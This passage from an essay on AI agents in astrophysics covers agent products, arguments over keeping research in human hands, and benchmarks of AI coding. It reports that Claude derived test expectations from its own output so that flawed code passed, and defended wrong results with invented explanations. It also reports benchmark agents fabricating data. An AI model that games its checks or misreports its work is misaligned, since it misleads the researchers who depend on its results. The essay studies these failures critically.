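These alternatives undermine the professor's reasoning about privacy more than any rule does. He judged full access better than no agent at all, but the relevant comparison is between full and limited access. An agent that can see only one project folder can still do the algebra, the code and the first draft, which presumably gave him most of his advantage. Access to the rest of the mailbox adds convenience but exposes nearly all the confidential material. Nobody has reported how much more work he got done with that extra access, and he may not have known.

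### Dots and Muse

By the end of 2026, large companies were offering the public AI agents with the kind of access that about a third of the people at the Princeton meeting had already given to agents.

Meta released Muse in September. *Introducing Muse* (2026), published by Meta, describes it as a personal agent with its own computer in the cloud, which keeps working after the user closes the app. Users decide whether it may only read their email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a record of what it has done. A second agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.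 That figure does not show how many of them connected their email.

Confidentiality still depends on trusting Meta. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Meta acknowledges it could technically get into a user's Muse machine, although its policy forbids this. Meta has promised a version that only the user can unlock, which might address a funder's objection about who can see the text.

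OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's examples included rerunning a research analysis. A dot also looks for useful things to do without being asked, though it can only read while it looks. Users can write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he agreed. To notice something like that, an agent has to look through its owner's affairs without being told what to look for, so a scientist's dot could come across a confidential manuscript.

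OpenAI has already loosened the defaults for dots. At launch, dots were off for organisations on its Enterprise plan until an administrator turned them on. On 2 December, OpenAI made them available on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). That day, it also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor, once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. A referee who approves one login to a journal's reviewing site could therefore give a dot access to every manuscript waiting there.

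## The case for keeping research in human hands

The professor at Princeton judged agents by how much more work he could do with them. Other astrophysicists argued in 2026 that extra output is a poor reason to hand research in their field to agents, because hardly anyone needs the results soon and much of the research's value comes from people doing it. Few of them want to give up AI altogether, but they disagree with the professor about which parts of the job to hand over.

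Most of the later contributions respond to David Hogg's *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), which he wrote after the Denario talk at his university. Hogg assumes that language models will keep improving until they analyse data as well as people do, so his case doesn't depend on machines being bad at the work. He admits that astronomers have made it easier for models to reach that level, because professional teams now deliver clean, calibrated data from missions such as Gaia, the European satellite that mapped the stars of the Milky Way. For work on such data, he thinks a data scientist who has taken one astronomy class may be better prepared than an astronomer who has taken one data science class.

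### David Hogg's premises

Hogg says astrophysics has no "clinical value", meaning that its results have no practical use. His test is whether applied work would expose a wrong result. If biologists make a mistake about a protein, a drug that relies on it fails. If economists get the link between unemployment and inflation wrong, central banks' policies stop working. But nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. Astronomers do help develop cameras and spacecraft with other uses, including aiming weapons, but those uses come from the instruments and would remain even if every published measurement were wrong. Hogg allows one exception, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

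If he is right, the work is not urgent. A student can take three years over a measurement that an agent could make in an evening, and the delay harms nobody. But mistakes can last longer, because there is no drug or other practical application whose failure would reveal them.

Hogg takes his premise about people from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A supervisor should give a graduate student a task because the student will gain from it, not only because somebody has to do it. So Hogg dislikes hearing that a model does something "better than a graduate student". People who say this usually mean writing code, reading papers and plotting results, which is how students learn. He wouldn't mind if they meant chores that students shouldn't be doing anyway.

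Kant's rule gives only limited support to the case for keeping research in human hands. A supervisor who gives an analysis to an agent isn't using a student as a means, because no student is involved. The rule covers how a department should treat the students it has, but not how many it should take.

The premise about trust is more practical. No astronomer can check everything a paper relies on, so everyone trusts coauthors, earlier papers and software for much of it. Hogg thinks this trust requires more than correct answers. Astronomers rely on astropy, a shared library of Python code, partly because named people wrote it and their reputations would suffer if it failed. He thinks neither Claude nor Anthropic will ever take responsibility for a result in that way. If nobody took responsibility for a large part of the literature, astronomers would still have to cite the relevant papers, but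 they would have to test each one first.

Another premise, which he calls his "hottest take," is that astrophysicists don't do astrophysics to find out the answers. He argues that anyone who can earn a doctorate in the subject could make enough money elsewhere to employ several astrophysicists, who would reach the answers sooner. People who only wanted the answers would therefore start a hedge fund and pay for an institute. Jim Simons did roughly that, and his foundation pays for the Flatiron.

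This argument is ingenious, but it proves less than Hogg wants. In *David Hogg on why we do astrophysics in the face of LLMs* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a Flatiron colleague of Hogg's doubted that people who are good at science would also be good at business. Someone may also want to understand the answer, and an employee can't do that for them. Astronomers also spend hours reading one another's results, which would be odd if they cared only about doing the work. The argument does show that they value the work as well as the results, so they would lose something if a machine gave them only the results.

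One of Hogg's premises favours the other side. He holds that since astrophysics produces nothing useful, its funding is in effect a gift, which astronomers mustn't waste. He concedes that if a model can do something important efficiently, they can't just ignore that. He notices that this conflicts with the premise about people but doesn't resolve it.

### The two policies he rejects

Under the policy Hogg calls "let-them-cook", models would conceive, carry out, write up and submit projects, and astronomers would mostly read and vet the papers. He takes the idea seriously because the team behind Denario has proposed it. It also does well by several of his own standards, because it would produce new knowledge efficiently, feed the public's love of astronomy and help physicists who study gravity or dark matter.

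He rejects it because people become astrophysicists only by doing new work. A generation that merely read what machines had found would never learn the subject, and eventually there would be no astrophysicists. That would leave no competent readers to do the vetting the policy depends on.

He does not think people and agents could simply share the field either. A model can finish in minutes a project that takes a capable team months, which makes it about 100,000 times faster, and many copies can run at once. He says he would be happy to hear why this is wrong, and suggests that good ideas might run out first. He also worries that nobody can reproduce the models' work, because they give different answers to the same prompt and companies constantly replace them.

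The opposite policy, "ban-and-punish", would forbid the use of models for all but menial tasks, such as summarising documentation, and penalise people who used them for more. Astrophysics would continue much as it did in 2019, but someone would have to enforce the ban. Hogg expects enforcement to fail or to take up much of the community's time, because models' work becomes harder to tell from a person's as the models improve. A ban would also be inefficient and would violate academic freedom, which he thinks students and postdocs deserve as much as professors do.

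The difficulty of policing a ban on agents is a stronger objection to it than academic freedom. Universities already limit academic freedom when honesty requires it, for instance by forbidding researchers to invent data. If agents threatened to end astrophysics, freedom alone would be a weak reason to allow them.

Hogg is sure there must be a middle way, but he isn't sure he can find it. He offers two rules of thumb from colleagues. One is to ask a model only for the kind of help a scientist might ask of a colleague who isn't a coauthor, such as speeding up some code but not writing it. That would rule out most of what the professor at Princeton was doing. The other is not to give readers text that took much less time to write than it takes to read. Hogg also wants scientists to disclose their use of models, and perhaps to publish every exchange. His own uses are modest. For this paper, he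 asked Claude about a half-remembered idea in literary criticism, got the word "post-structuralism", and then read the Wikipedia page.

### How colleagues responded

Hogg received about 100 emails within a few days, according to Sokol, in a field of only a few thousand people. Some senders disagreed with him, but many thanked him for publishing what astronomers had been saying in coffee shops. "Flatiron fell apart," he told Sokol. Colleagues there who had expected AI to bring major changes within years began to talk about such changes coming within weeks.

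Minas Karamanis supported the premise about people in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026). He argued that if the results have no practical use, then training people to think about hard problems is the only part of astrophysics that anyone needed, and a machine that takes over the process removes that part. He doubts astronomers will deliberately choose either extreme policy. He expects them to drift into accepting plausible answers when they are tired or close to a deadline, until they can no longer explain their own results.

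Hogg's Flatiron colleague enjoyed the paper but thought it described a kinder profession than the real one. Hogg denies that papers and citations are the "coin" of anything. The colleague replied that hiring and promotion committees plainly treat them that way, which Hogg partly concedes later in the paper. The colleague also couldn't see how Hogg could find "no signs of intelligence" in programs that converse fluently in 200 languages about almost any subject.

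The Cambridge astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris replied in *Nature Astronomy* with *Large language models are not the problem* (2026). She distinguishes augmenting astrophysicists, by giving them better tools for their own thinking, from automating astrophysics, by building systems that do the science without them. She uses Claude to look for gaps in an argument before she takes it to a collaborator. Members of her team write code with AI, then test it, review it and store a fixed version. By her distinction, the professor at Princeton was augmenting his work at first, when he read each change in Cursor, and moved towards automating it when he stopped reading the changes.

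Peiris's practice of having people check a program and then freeze it largely resolves Hogg's worry about reproducibility, at least for code. Once the program is frozen, it doesn't matter that the model would write it differently tomorrow. The worry remains where a model's judgement goes straight into the conclusions, and Peiris is also worried about those cases. She thinks science is at risk when nobody fully understands how a project got from its question to its answer.

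She is less convincing about the people whom models might replace. If a model can reproduce someone's contribution, she writes, the activity was "not sufficiently scientific to begin with". That is a fair comment on papers that run an old program on new data. But by this standard, what counts as scientific changes every time a company releases a better model. An analysis that took insight in 2024 doesn't become unscientific because a model can do it in 2026.

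### Natalie Hogg on interpretation

Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at Cambridge, used to favour banning and punishing the use of AI in research. Then she joined a research group that was well ahead of most astronomers in its use of agents, and she used them almost daily for eight months. In *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026), she reports that agents usually debug code faster than she can. She still thinks nobody should use them to produce most or all of a paper. She is a postdoc on a fixed-term contract, and notes that senior people have done most of the arguing so far, although their careers are in much less danger.

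Her argument starts from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to collecting statistics on research. The manual counts an activity as research only if it is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible, and it treats human input as essential to creativity. She adds that research needs human interpretation. Suppose an astronomer posted a single page with a name, a value for the expansion rate of the universe and its error bars. Nobody would accept it as a contribution, because the astronomer hasn't explained what the number means, compared it with other measurements or opened that interpretation to criticism.

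Users of agents often reply that a human stays "in the loop". She answers that people can delegate a calculation because they can verify the result, but an interpretation has no known right answer to compare it with. Anyone who questions an interpretation is already interpreting. In her view, users who can do that should write the interpretation themselves, and those who can't do it cannot honestly take responsibility for the agent's version.

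She is right about users who can't judge what the agent has written, but what she says about capable users undermines her conclusion. If questioning an interpretation is interpretation, then an astronomer who doubts an agent's draft, tests it and rewrites half of it has interpreted the result. Supervisors often do this with students' drafts. She could still argue that scientists think better when they start from a blank page. That may well be true, because a fluent draft makes it harder to think of anything else, but it is a claim about psychology, which she can't establish by defining research.

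She also separates calculation from interpretation too sharply. Suppose a star fades and an agent attributes this to a cloud of dust. Fine dust dims blue light more than red, so an astronomer can check by observing the star through two filters. If both colours fade equally, the agent is probably wrong. Astronomers can test the consequences of many interpretations in this way, although they may wait decades to test the grandest ones.

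Whether agents remove human interpretation depends on how people use them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They usually supplied the idea when developing a specific research question, but they often asked the model what to investigate in the first place. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI in some capacity, and chat logs can't show what a scientist checks outside the chat. People still seem to be involved, though less so at the start of a project than one might expect.

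Staying involved is harder when an agent works for hours. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that complex systems record more steps than a person can review. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) offers a more workable standard than reading everything. Researchers have long run software without knowing all its inner workings, but they need to understand its assumptions well enough to judge what the results support. An astronomer could meet that standard without reading every line, but could easily fail it when rushed.

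Natalie Hogg expects agents to produce "hollow" papers that contain no human understanding. As these accumulate, she argues, astronomers will stop trusting the literature and then one another, a process she calls "deliteration". There are some early signs of it. In *Computers can help us do science*, the Oxford astrophysicist Héloïse Stevance (2026) criticises the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who had accepted papers containing more than 100 invented citations. They replied that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers don't necessarily invalidate the papers' content. That is true, but a reader who finds an invented reference can reasonably wonder what else the authors didn't check.

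*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers and academic partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Falling trust would produce that demand, but so would having more work to check. Peiris adds that astronomers were publishing thin and badly checked papers for decades before language models existed. Hollow papers seem likely to cause distrust, but how much will depend on whether readers can find out which papers someone has checked and will defend.

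Natalie Hogg wouldn't punish anybody. She thinks companies design their products to keep people using them, and compares the wait for an agent's next message to the thrill of a slot machine. She wants authors to declare that they did all the interpretation themselves, to publish their data, and to get contracts of at least four or five years so they don't have to rush. The declaration would be about as hard to enforce as a ban, because editors can't tell who thought of a paragraph. Publishing the data would help more, because sceptical readers could then reanalyse them.

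### Results that nobody understands

Kipping sympathises with both sides. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, he uses AI to compute derivatives and clean up the sound on his videos, and for a project called TARS he used it to collect the properties of graphene and analyse mechanical stress. He sees creativity as his own strength and AI as a way to amplify it. Yet he fears results that nobody can understand, like his imagined fusion reactor, and he isn't sure he wants to live in a world where "everything is just magic". He compares science to art, where museum visitors care about the painter's story as well as the picture.

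Someone can enjoy a tool and still dread what its successors might do. But his fear covers several situations, some much more harmful than others.

Often one person doesn't understand a result but somebody else does. Most astronomers, for example, couldn't rewrite the software that calibrates their images. This does no harm as long as they can find the people who wrote it, and science has long worked this way.

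Occasionally a result is useful even though no one understands it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is close to an example. The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* (2025) that it predicts structures without explaining the physics or the path by which a protein folds. Laboratories can still check a prediction by determining the protein's shape experimentally. Kipping's reactor might be similar. Engineers could measure the electricity it produced without knowing why it worked, but they would have much more trouble predicting its behavior after twenty years or an earthquake.

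The problem is most serious when nobody can check the result either. Astronomers face this more often than most scientists. As David Hogg notes, no supernova repeats, and confirming the smallest planets that the Kepler space telescope found on long orbits would take another mission like Kepler. Astronomers often have to check such claims by inspecting the data and the code. If an agent's analysis is too long or too strange for anyone to inspect, they lose that check too, and no practical application will expose a mistake. Astronomy's lack of practical use means there is no hurry for results, but it also makes human understanding more important.

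People can sometimes come to understand a result after an AI has produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts reporting discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics. *AI-assisted science* (Manton Reece, 2026) quotes the company's description of them as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The release clearly made David Hogg's February statement that models "make only slop" out of date. It also gave the experts roughly the role that let-them-cook assigns to people. They may find the work absorbing, but they could take it on because they had spent years doing their own research.

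### Whether scientists want the answers or the work

Cecilia Garraffo of the Center for Astrophysics has replied bluntly to such arguments. Sokol had been looking at a 1934 glass photographic plate on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert, one of Harvard's human "computers", had marked hundreds of galaxies by hand. Her work helped to measure the mass of a galaxy cluster and supported an early proposal of dark matter. Sokol asked Garraffo what would happen if people no longer made such discoveries. Garraffo answered that the work had clearly been tedious, and that she found a truth like general relativity more romantic. She said that astronomers should use tools if they can reach such truths faster and better, and that covering up the truth so that people can feel they discovered it is "very narcissistic, in a way".

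Garraffo is a working astrophysicist who wants the answers, which counts against David Hogg's claim that none of his colleagues do. She is also right that the public didn't agree to pay for astronomers' satisfaction. But her charge applies best to someone who would hide an existing answer, and neither David nor Natalie Hogg proposes that. They want people to remain able to find and understand the next answer, which is a less selfish aim.

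Garraffo's preferences are more mixed than the quotation suggests. Claude and ChatGPT had failed to solve a hard problem she gave them about rotating black holes. She told Sokol that it would be ideal, "maybe selfishly", if models became good enough to solve it and then stopped improving. People would still choose the questions and have the fun of working out what the answers meant. After that, she said, "we have to press the brakes". So she would also slow the search for truth for the sake of the people doing it, but later than her critics would.

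Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, thinks of science as a social activity, by and for humans. He uses Claude to build a model for solar physics, but he expects months spent on a problem with another person to be more rewarding than minutes with the most brilliant chatbot. He told Sokol that he saw no reason to rush even to understand the universe if it meant "a step back in the human experience". David Hogg similarly compares astronomy to novels and poetry, which are good for people to write as well as read. Many governments pay for orchestras even though recordings are cheaper, so public money for human astronomy isn't absurd. But they don't pay for very many orchestras, so they may not pay for many astronomers either.

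In a more cheerful Nautilus essay, *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue that people who expect machines to replace scientists have confused science with its useful products, when much of it is a search for understanding. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play chess than ever, and grandmasters train with programs that can beat them. People don't think less of marathon runners because cars are faster. Cheap quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry, which recovered by making ingenious mechanical watches that no one strictly needs.

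The comparisons with chess and running have an unaddressed weakness. Human chess survives partly because tournaments ban players from consulting computers, and marathon officials would disqualify a runner who took a car. Competitive games depend on such bans, which David Hogg considers unworkable in science. Chess players can also start a new game whenever they like, but nobody can discover dark matter again. On Hogg's account, repeating known measurements isn't enough to make someone an astrophysicist. If machines made the discoveries first, people could still do science as a hobby, but it would no longer be the activity he wants to protect.

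Kempes and Krakauer offer a better answer with a thought experiment about an alien that lands on Earth already knowing everything we hope to discover. Scientists would have to learn to communicate with it, work out what it knew and argue about what that meant, which could take generations. That is believable, and the experts who studied OpenAI's manuscripts were doing something similar. The work would keep scientists busy, but they would be studying someone else's discoveries.

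### Fields where lives depend on the results

These arguments weaken when people need the result. Roberto Trotta (2025), in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*, describes the main aim of academia as "advancing knowledge for humans", and wants to restrain the use of AI to protect that aim. A cancer patient would probably care more about the treatment than the knowledge. David Hogg accepts this, and says there might be room for debate in sciences whose results help people. Karamanis contrasts astrophysics with research on Alzheimer's disease, where a cure would be invaluable whether a person or an AI discovered it.

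Medical researchers still owe their students an education, but they can't justify delaying a treatment to provide it. The same is true of Hogg's one exception in astronomy, working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. If an agent could do that sooner, a supervisor shouldn't save the calculation for a student.

The need for understanding also varies by field. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients slept and woke up again. A trial can test a drug that nobody understands, but understanding matters more in astronomy, where no one can rerun a supernova. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that findings in much of empirical science are verified against nature, through experiments, controls and independent replication. It also warns that agents which only speed up the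 analysis can produce many plausible but false findings. Even if an agent proposes a thousand more promising molecules, each one still has to go through a trial that takes years.

Understanding also has a practical use in medicine. A trial with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect, and doctors who know how a drug works are more likely to predict whom it will harm. People still have to decide what is worth studying. *Research with AI Agents* concludes that formal criteria can't fully capture how much a question matters to patients, so experts have to judge it. Medical researchers therefore have good reasons to keep choosing the questions and designing the trials themselves, but much less reason than astronomers to do the analysis by hand.

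## Whether AI outclasses scientists at writing software

The claim that AI writes far better code than people do was the only one that nobody at the Princeton meeting disputed. Astrophysicists use code every day because they can't study a galaxy in a laboratory. Data pipelines turn a telescope's raw detector counts into brightnesses and spectra, and simulation codes calculate how gas, stars and dark matter behave over billions of years. A mistake in such a program can affect every paper that relies on it, so the people at the meeting who write simulation codes had good reason to resist the claim.

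One programmer can be better than another by working faster, making fewer mistakes, or organising a large program so that colleagues can still change it ten years later. A scientific programmer must also know whether the code describes the right physics. "Complete coding supremacy" would mean that AI beat people at all of these, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Speed

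The best-known experiment on speed found that AI slowed programmers down. In the first half of 2025 METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They also greatly overestimated how much the tools would help them. The professor doesn't seem to have timed his own work, so he could have made the same mistake.

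METR (2026) then reported on a follow-up that had begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because people and tasks that would have shown it were dropping out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. That tenfold difference matches the professor's "order of magnitude", but it is one person's guess about the tasks most favourable to AI.

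Both trials tested people on projects they knew well, where an assistant has the least to add. Assistants can help much more with tedious tasks in software that scientists barely know, which scientists often face. Yuan-Sen Ting of Ohio State University, who was once at the Institute, gave an example in a 2026 talk at Rutgers. Astronomers measure how much light each chemical element removes from a star's spectrum, and they have traditionally adjusted these measurements by eye. Ting once hired an experienced postdoc who spent six months doing this for a few hundred spectra. An agent redid the job in a few hours for about $100, and its results agreed with the postdoc's. The comparison leaves out the time Ting's group spent rewriting an old astronomy program so that an agent could use it, but they only had to do that once.

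### Programs that run and are wrong

Scientific code can fail without anybody noticing. For example, a program might simulate a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring using Euler's method, the simplest one, which calculates the force and velocity at each step and assumes they stay the same until the next. If the program takes 1,000 steps per bounce, this small error adds about 4% to the weight's energy with every bounce, so the energy doubles after about 18 bounces when it should stay constant. The program never crashes, and its output is a smooth, plausible curve. If an astronomer simulates a planet's orbit with the same method, the planet drifts slowly away from its star.

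*Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) similarly cautions that a fluid simulation can run without any warnings and still produce turbulence that violates the conservation of energy. Ordinary software tests usually compare a program's output with a known answer, which may not exist for a new simulation.

Wrong conventions cause the same trouble. *FUSION* (2026) describes an AI assistant that prepared the input for FRESCO, an established nuclear-physics program. The assistant used the wrong convention for the size of a nucleus, which made every radius 22% too large. FRESCO still accepted the input and produced a smooth graph of how particles scatter.

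Two other tests of agents in physics found the same kind of failure. In *LQCDMaster* (2026), an agent wrote programs for calculating how quarks behave inside particles. Automatic checks caught most of its mistakes, but several programs that passed the checks and ran properly gave different numbers from experts' programs. *PRBench* (2026) had agents reproduce physics papers. One agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no output. The agents almost never traced a strange result to its cause, and some resorted to inventing data.

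### A cosmology code written by Claude

In the best-documented case in astrophysics, Claude wrote an entire program of about 12,000 lines that calculates distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, *spectroxide*, 2026). This spectrum is almost exactly that of an ideal glowing body at a single temperature, but energy released early on, for instance by decaying dark matter, would have distorted it slightly. No open-source program did the full calculation, so Claude had to work from published papers.

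The three physicists, at Boston University, gave Claude a general instruction and a few key references. It produced a working first version in about 21 hours of activity over two days. About three weeks of intensive joint work followed, and they estimate that the project took weeks instead of several months. They rarely read the code and looked at graphs and printed diagnostics instead, much as the professor at Princeton did once he stopped following each edit.

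The physicists describe five physics errors that passed every automated test and that a person had to find. In one, Claude divided by the density of electrons where it shouldn't have, which made one source of radiation about 100 billion times too weak. The program passed 375 tests with this error because Claude had taken the expected values for the relevant tests from the program's own output. The physicists noticed only when they compared their results with a published paper. Checking the units would have caught the error, since the extra division gave units of volume to a quantity that should have had no units.

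Another error was not visible in the output. As the universe expands, matter cools faster than radiation, so the electrons should be very slightly cooler than the radiation around them. Let ρ be the ratio of the electron temperature to the radiation temperature, and Λ the expansion rate in the program's units. The correct equation has a cooling term −Λρ, which gives ρ = 1/(1 + Λ), just below 1. Claude wrote −Λ(ρ − 1), which gives ρ = (1 + Λ)/(1 + Λ). That is exactly 1 at any expansion rate, so the electrons stayed at the same temperature as the radiation. The missing effect was far smaller than the signals in the tests, so every test passed. The physicists found the mistake when they read the equation in the draft of their own paper and saw that it made no sense.

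The physicists were most troubled that when they questioned a result, Claude repeatedly came up with plausible reasons why it was right. It explained the missing radiation by saying that another process dominated at all times, which was false but consistent with the faulty output. They had to insist on independent checks before it dropped such explanations. This casts some doubt on the professor's habit of discussing results with a model, at least when the same model produced them.

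Physicists also drop terms and confuse units, and nobody wrote the same program by hand for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have made fewer errors. But Claude's advantage here was speed, and the physicists were clearly better at recognising a wrong answer. Baker and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were probably a little newer than anything the professor had used by the time of the meeting.

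### From January to December 2026

The nearest thing to a test of the professor's claim at the time was *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), published a few months earlier. It gave agents 20 published astrophysics papers with their data and set 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the paper. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a table that met four conditions, would take an expert a few minutes. The hardest, such as rebuilding a program that calculates gravitational forces among many particles, would take several weeks. The researchers removed the answers from the papers, and an agent got credit for a task only if all its numbers were close enough to the published ones.

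The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average. Its score rose to 39% when the researchers counted only its best attempt, so it could do many of the tasks but not reliably. Ciucă, one of the researchers, attributes 45% of the failures to technical problems, 35% to procedural mistakes and 20% to giving up too soon. An expert could spot the procedural mistakes, but someone outside the field might not. The agents had fairly basic tools, a six-hour limit and no human supervisor, so an experienced user would have got better results from them.

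Agents did better at reproducing papers in social science, where the methods are more standard. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had them rewrite the analysis code for 48 papers that people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, more than 85% of the results had the same sign as the original result, and more than 70% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

METR also estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before an agent fails at it half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, aigazine gives METR's estimate as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from just under 2 hours to more than 20. That is impressive, but a programmer who failed at half of all five-hour jobs wouldn't usually be called supreme. The people in the comparison were also new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons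 of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would know a simulation code much less well than the scientist who wrote it.

Models then improved so quickly that METR ran out of suitable tasks. In May 2026 it added a notice that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A better record for scientific work is the benchmark released in August by Terminal-Bench, a project led by Stanford University researchers. Scientists proposed 920 tasks from their own research, and 70 passed review. The reviewers rejected anything the best models could already do easily. In one astronomy task, the agent must analyse microwave background data, work out what is wrong with a model of the data, and extend the model to remove the resulting bias.

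Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard shows how far agents got within a few months.

| Model | Released in 2026 | All 70 tasks | 17 physical-science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 10.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% | 58.8% |
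| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 63.3% | 60.8% |

The July models scored low partly because the reviewers chose tasks that were hard for those models, which makes the September scores more striking. The astronomy task also needs some of the judgement that Claude lacked in the Boston project, so agents may be catching up with scientists in judgement too. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the whole set cost about $5,000, or $71 a task, which is cheap compared with a scientist's time.

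On well-defined simulation problems, the best agents now rarely make mistakes. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) set 50 tasks in writing physics simulations for graphics processors, a specialist skill, and both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every one, including on inputs they hadn't seen. Few astronomers could match that record. Other models did worse, and Qwen 3.8 Max passed only about half the tasks. The two top models' programs were often slower than they could have been, and Claude Opus 5 met the stricter of two speed standards on at most 22% of the tasks.

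The professor's claim was therefore premature in January, except perhaps about speed. By December the best models probably outclassed people at writing most programs that an astronomer can specify exactly and test against a known answer. The claim is harder to judge for other programs, partly because neither ReplicationBench nor Terminal-Bench-Science reports how often human scientists succeed at the same tasks under the same conditions.

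### Large programs

Simulation codes pose a different difficulty, as the people in the room who had written them knew. These programs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, many times the size of the Boston program, and dozens of people may need to understand and change them. Ting thinks Claude can easily adapt a simple program for agents to use, but that people still have to do much of the work for a huge program.

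A program can pass its tests and still be badly designed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models still have trouble with this. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% on the general coding tasks in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Snorkel AI reports that the same model ranks first with only 39.3% on another benchmark, which also grades solutions for a senior engineer's taste.

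The Boston program had a typical problem of this kind. Part of the program exists in two versions, each in a different programming language, and Claude had corrected an error in only one of them. A referee found the remaining error with the help of a language model. The physicists then added a test that compares the two versions at several hundred points, and its first run revealed five more differences. The main solver was unaffected, but a program of half a million lines would have many more places where such differences could go unnoticed.

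### Checking an agent's code

Careful astronomers have adapted mostly by changing what they check. Ciucă uses a project file, a plan, tests and a notebook to make the work easier to follow, but the tests are reliable only if their expected answers are correct. Ciucă also wants to have enough expertise to verify the work, understand it well enough to defend and reproduce it, know the journal or conference's rules on AI, and be comfortable with a front-page newspaper story about how the work was done.

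Baker and colleagues now require the expected answer in every test to come from outside the program. It can come from a published value, a formula for a simple case or a conservation law. The last two work even when the physics is too new for there to be published results. They also have Claude check the units of each quantity before anyone looks at the numbers. Claude does this well when asked, and they noticed fewer serious errors once the check became routine. FUSION takes a similar approach to input files. Its agent has to start from an input that is known to work and can't report a result that hasn't passed a numerical check.

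Keeping records also helps. Claude kept reverting to wrong assumptions between sessions, so the physicists had it maintain a file of conventions and past mistakes. They had to review the file because some early entries were wrong. They regret losing the transcripts of the first sessions. Claude Code deleted them automatically after 30 days, so nobody can now check exactly how the first version came about.

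The physicists also used separate agents as reviewers. These worked best when the physicists said that somebody else had written the code and asked for help writing a critical rebuttal, since a model that tends to agree with its user will then look for faults. The reviewers found real errors this way, but also reported some that didn't exist. After Claude corrected the cooling equation, the reviewers audited that part of the program at the physicists' request and reported no remaining problems. The results still disagreed with published tables, but Claude dismissed the disagreement as expected. It traced the disagreement to a second mistake in the same cooling term only after one of the physicists independently checked the electrons' temperature.

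## How much of a physicist's work AI can do

Besides coding, the professor's estimate included analytical reasoning, mathematics and problem-solving. By the end of 2026, physicists had tested agents on all three. Whether those tests support his estimate depends on what he meant by 90%, which could mean 90% of the hours, the tasks or the value of the results. An agent that does 90% by one measure may do far less by another.

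### What the 90% could measure

When someone describes his own working week, the most natural reading of "90%" is probably a share of his hours. Suppose a project would take an astrophysicist 100 hours without AI, and he delegates 60, 90 or 99 of those hours to an agent and does the rest himself. In the last two columns, he must also spend a third of the delegated time checking the agent's work.

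| Hours delegated | Hours he still works | Gain with no checking | Hours of checking | Gain with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2.5 times | 20 | 1.7 times |
| 90 | 10 | 10 times | 30 | 2.5 times |
| 99 | 1 | 100 times | 33 | 2.9 times |

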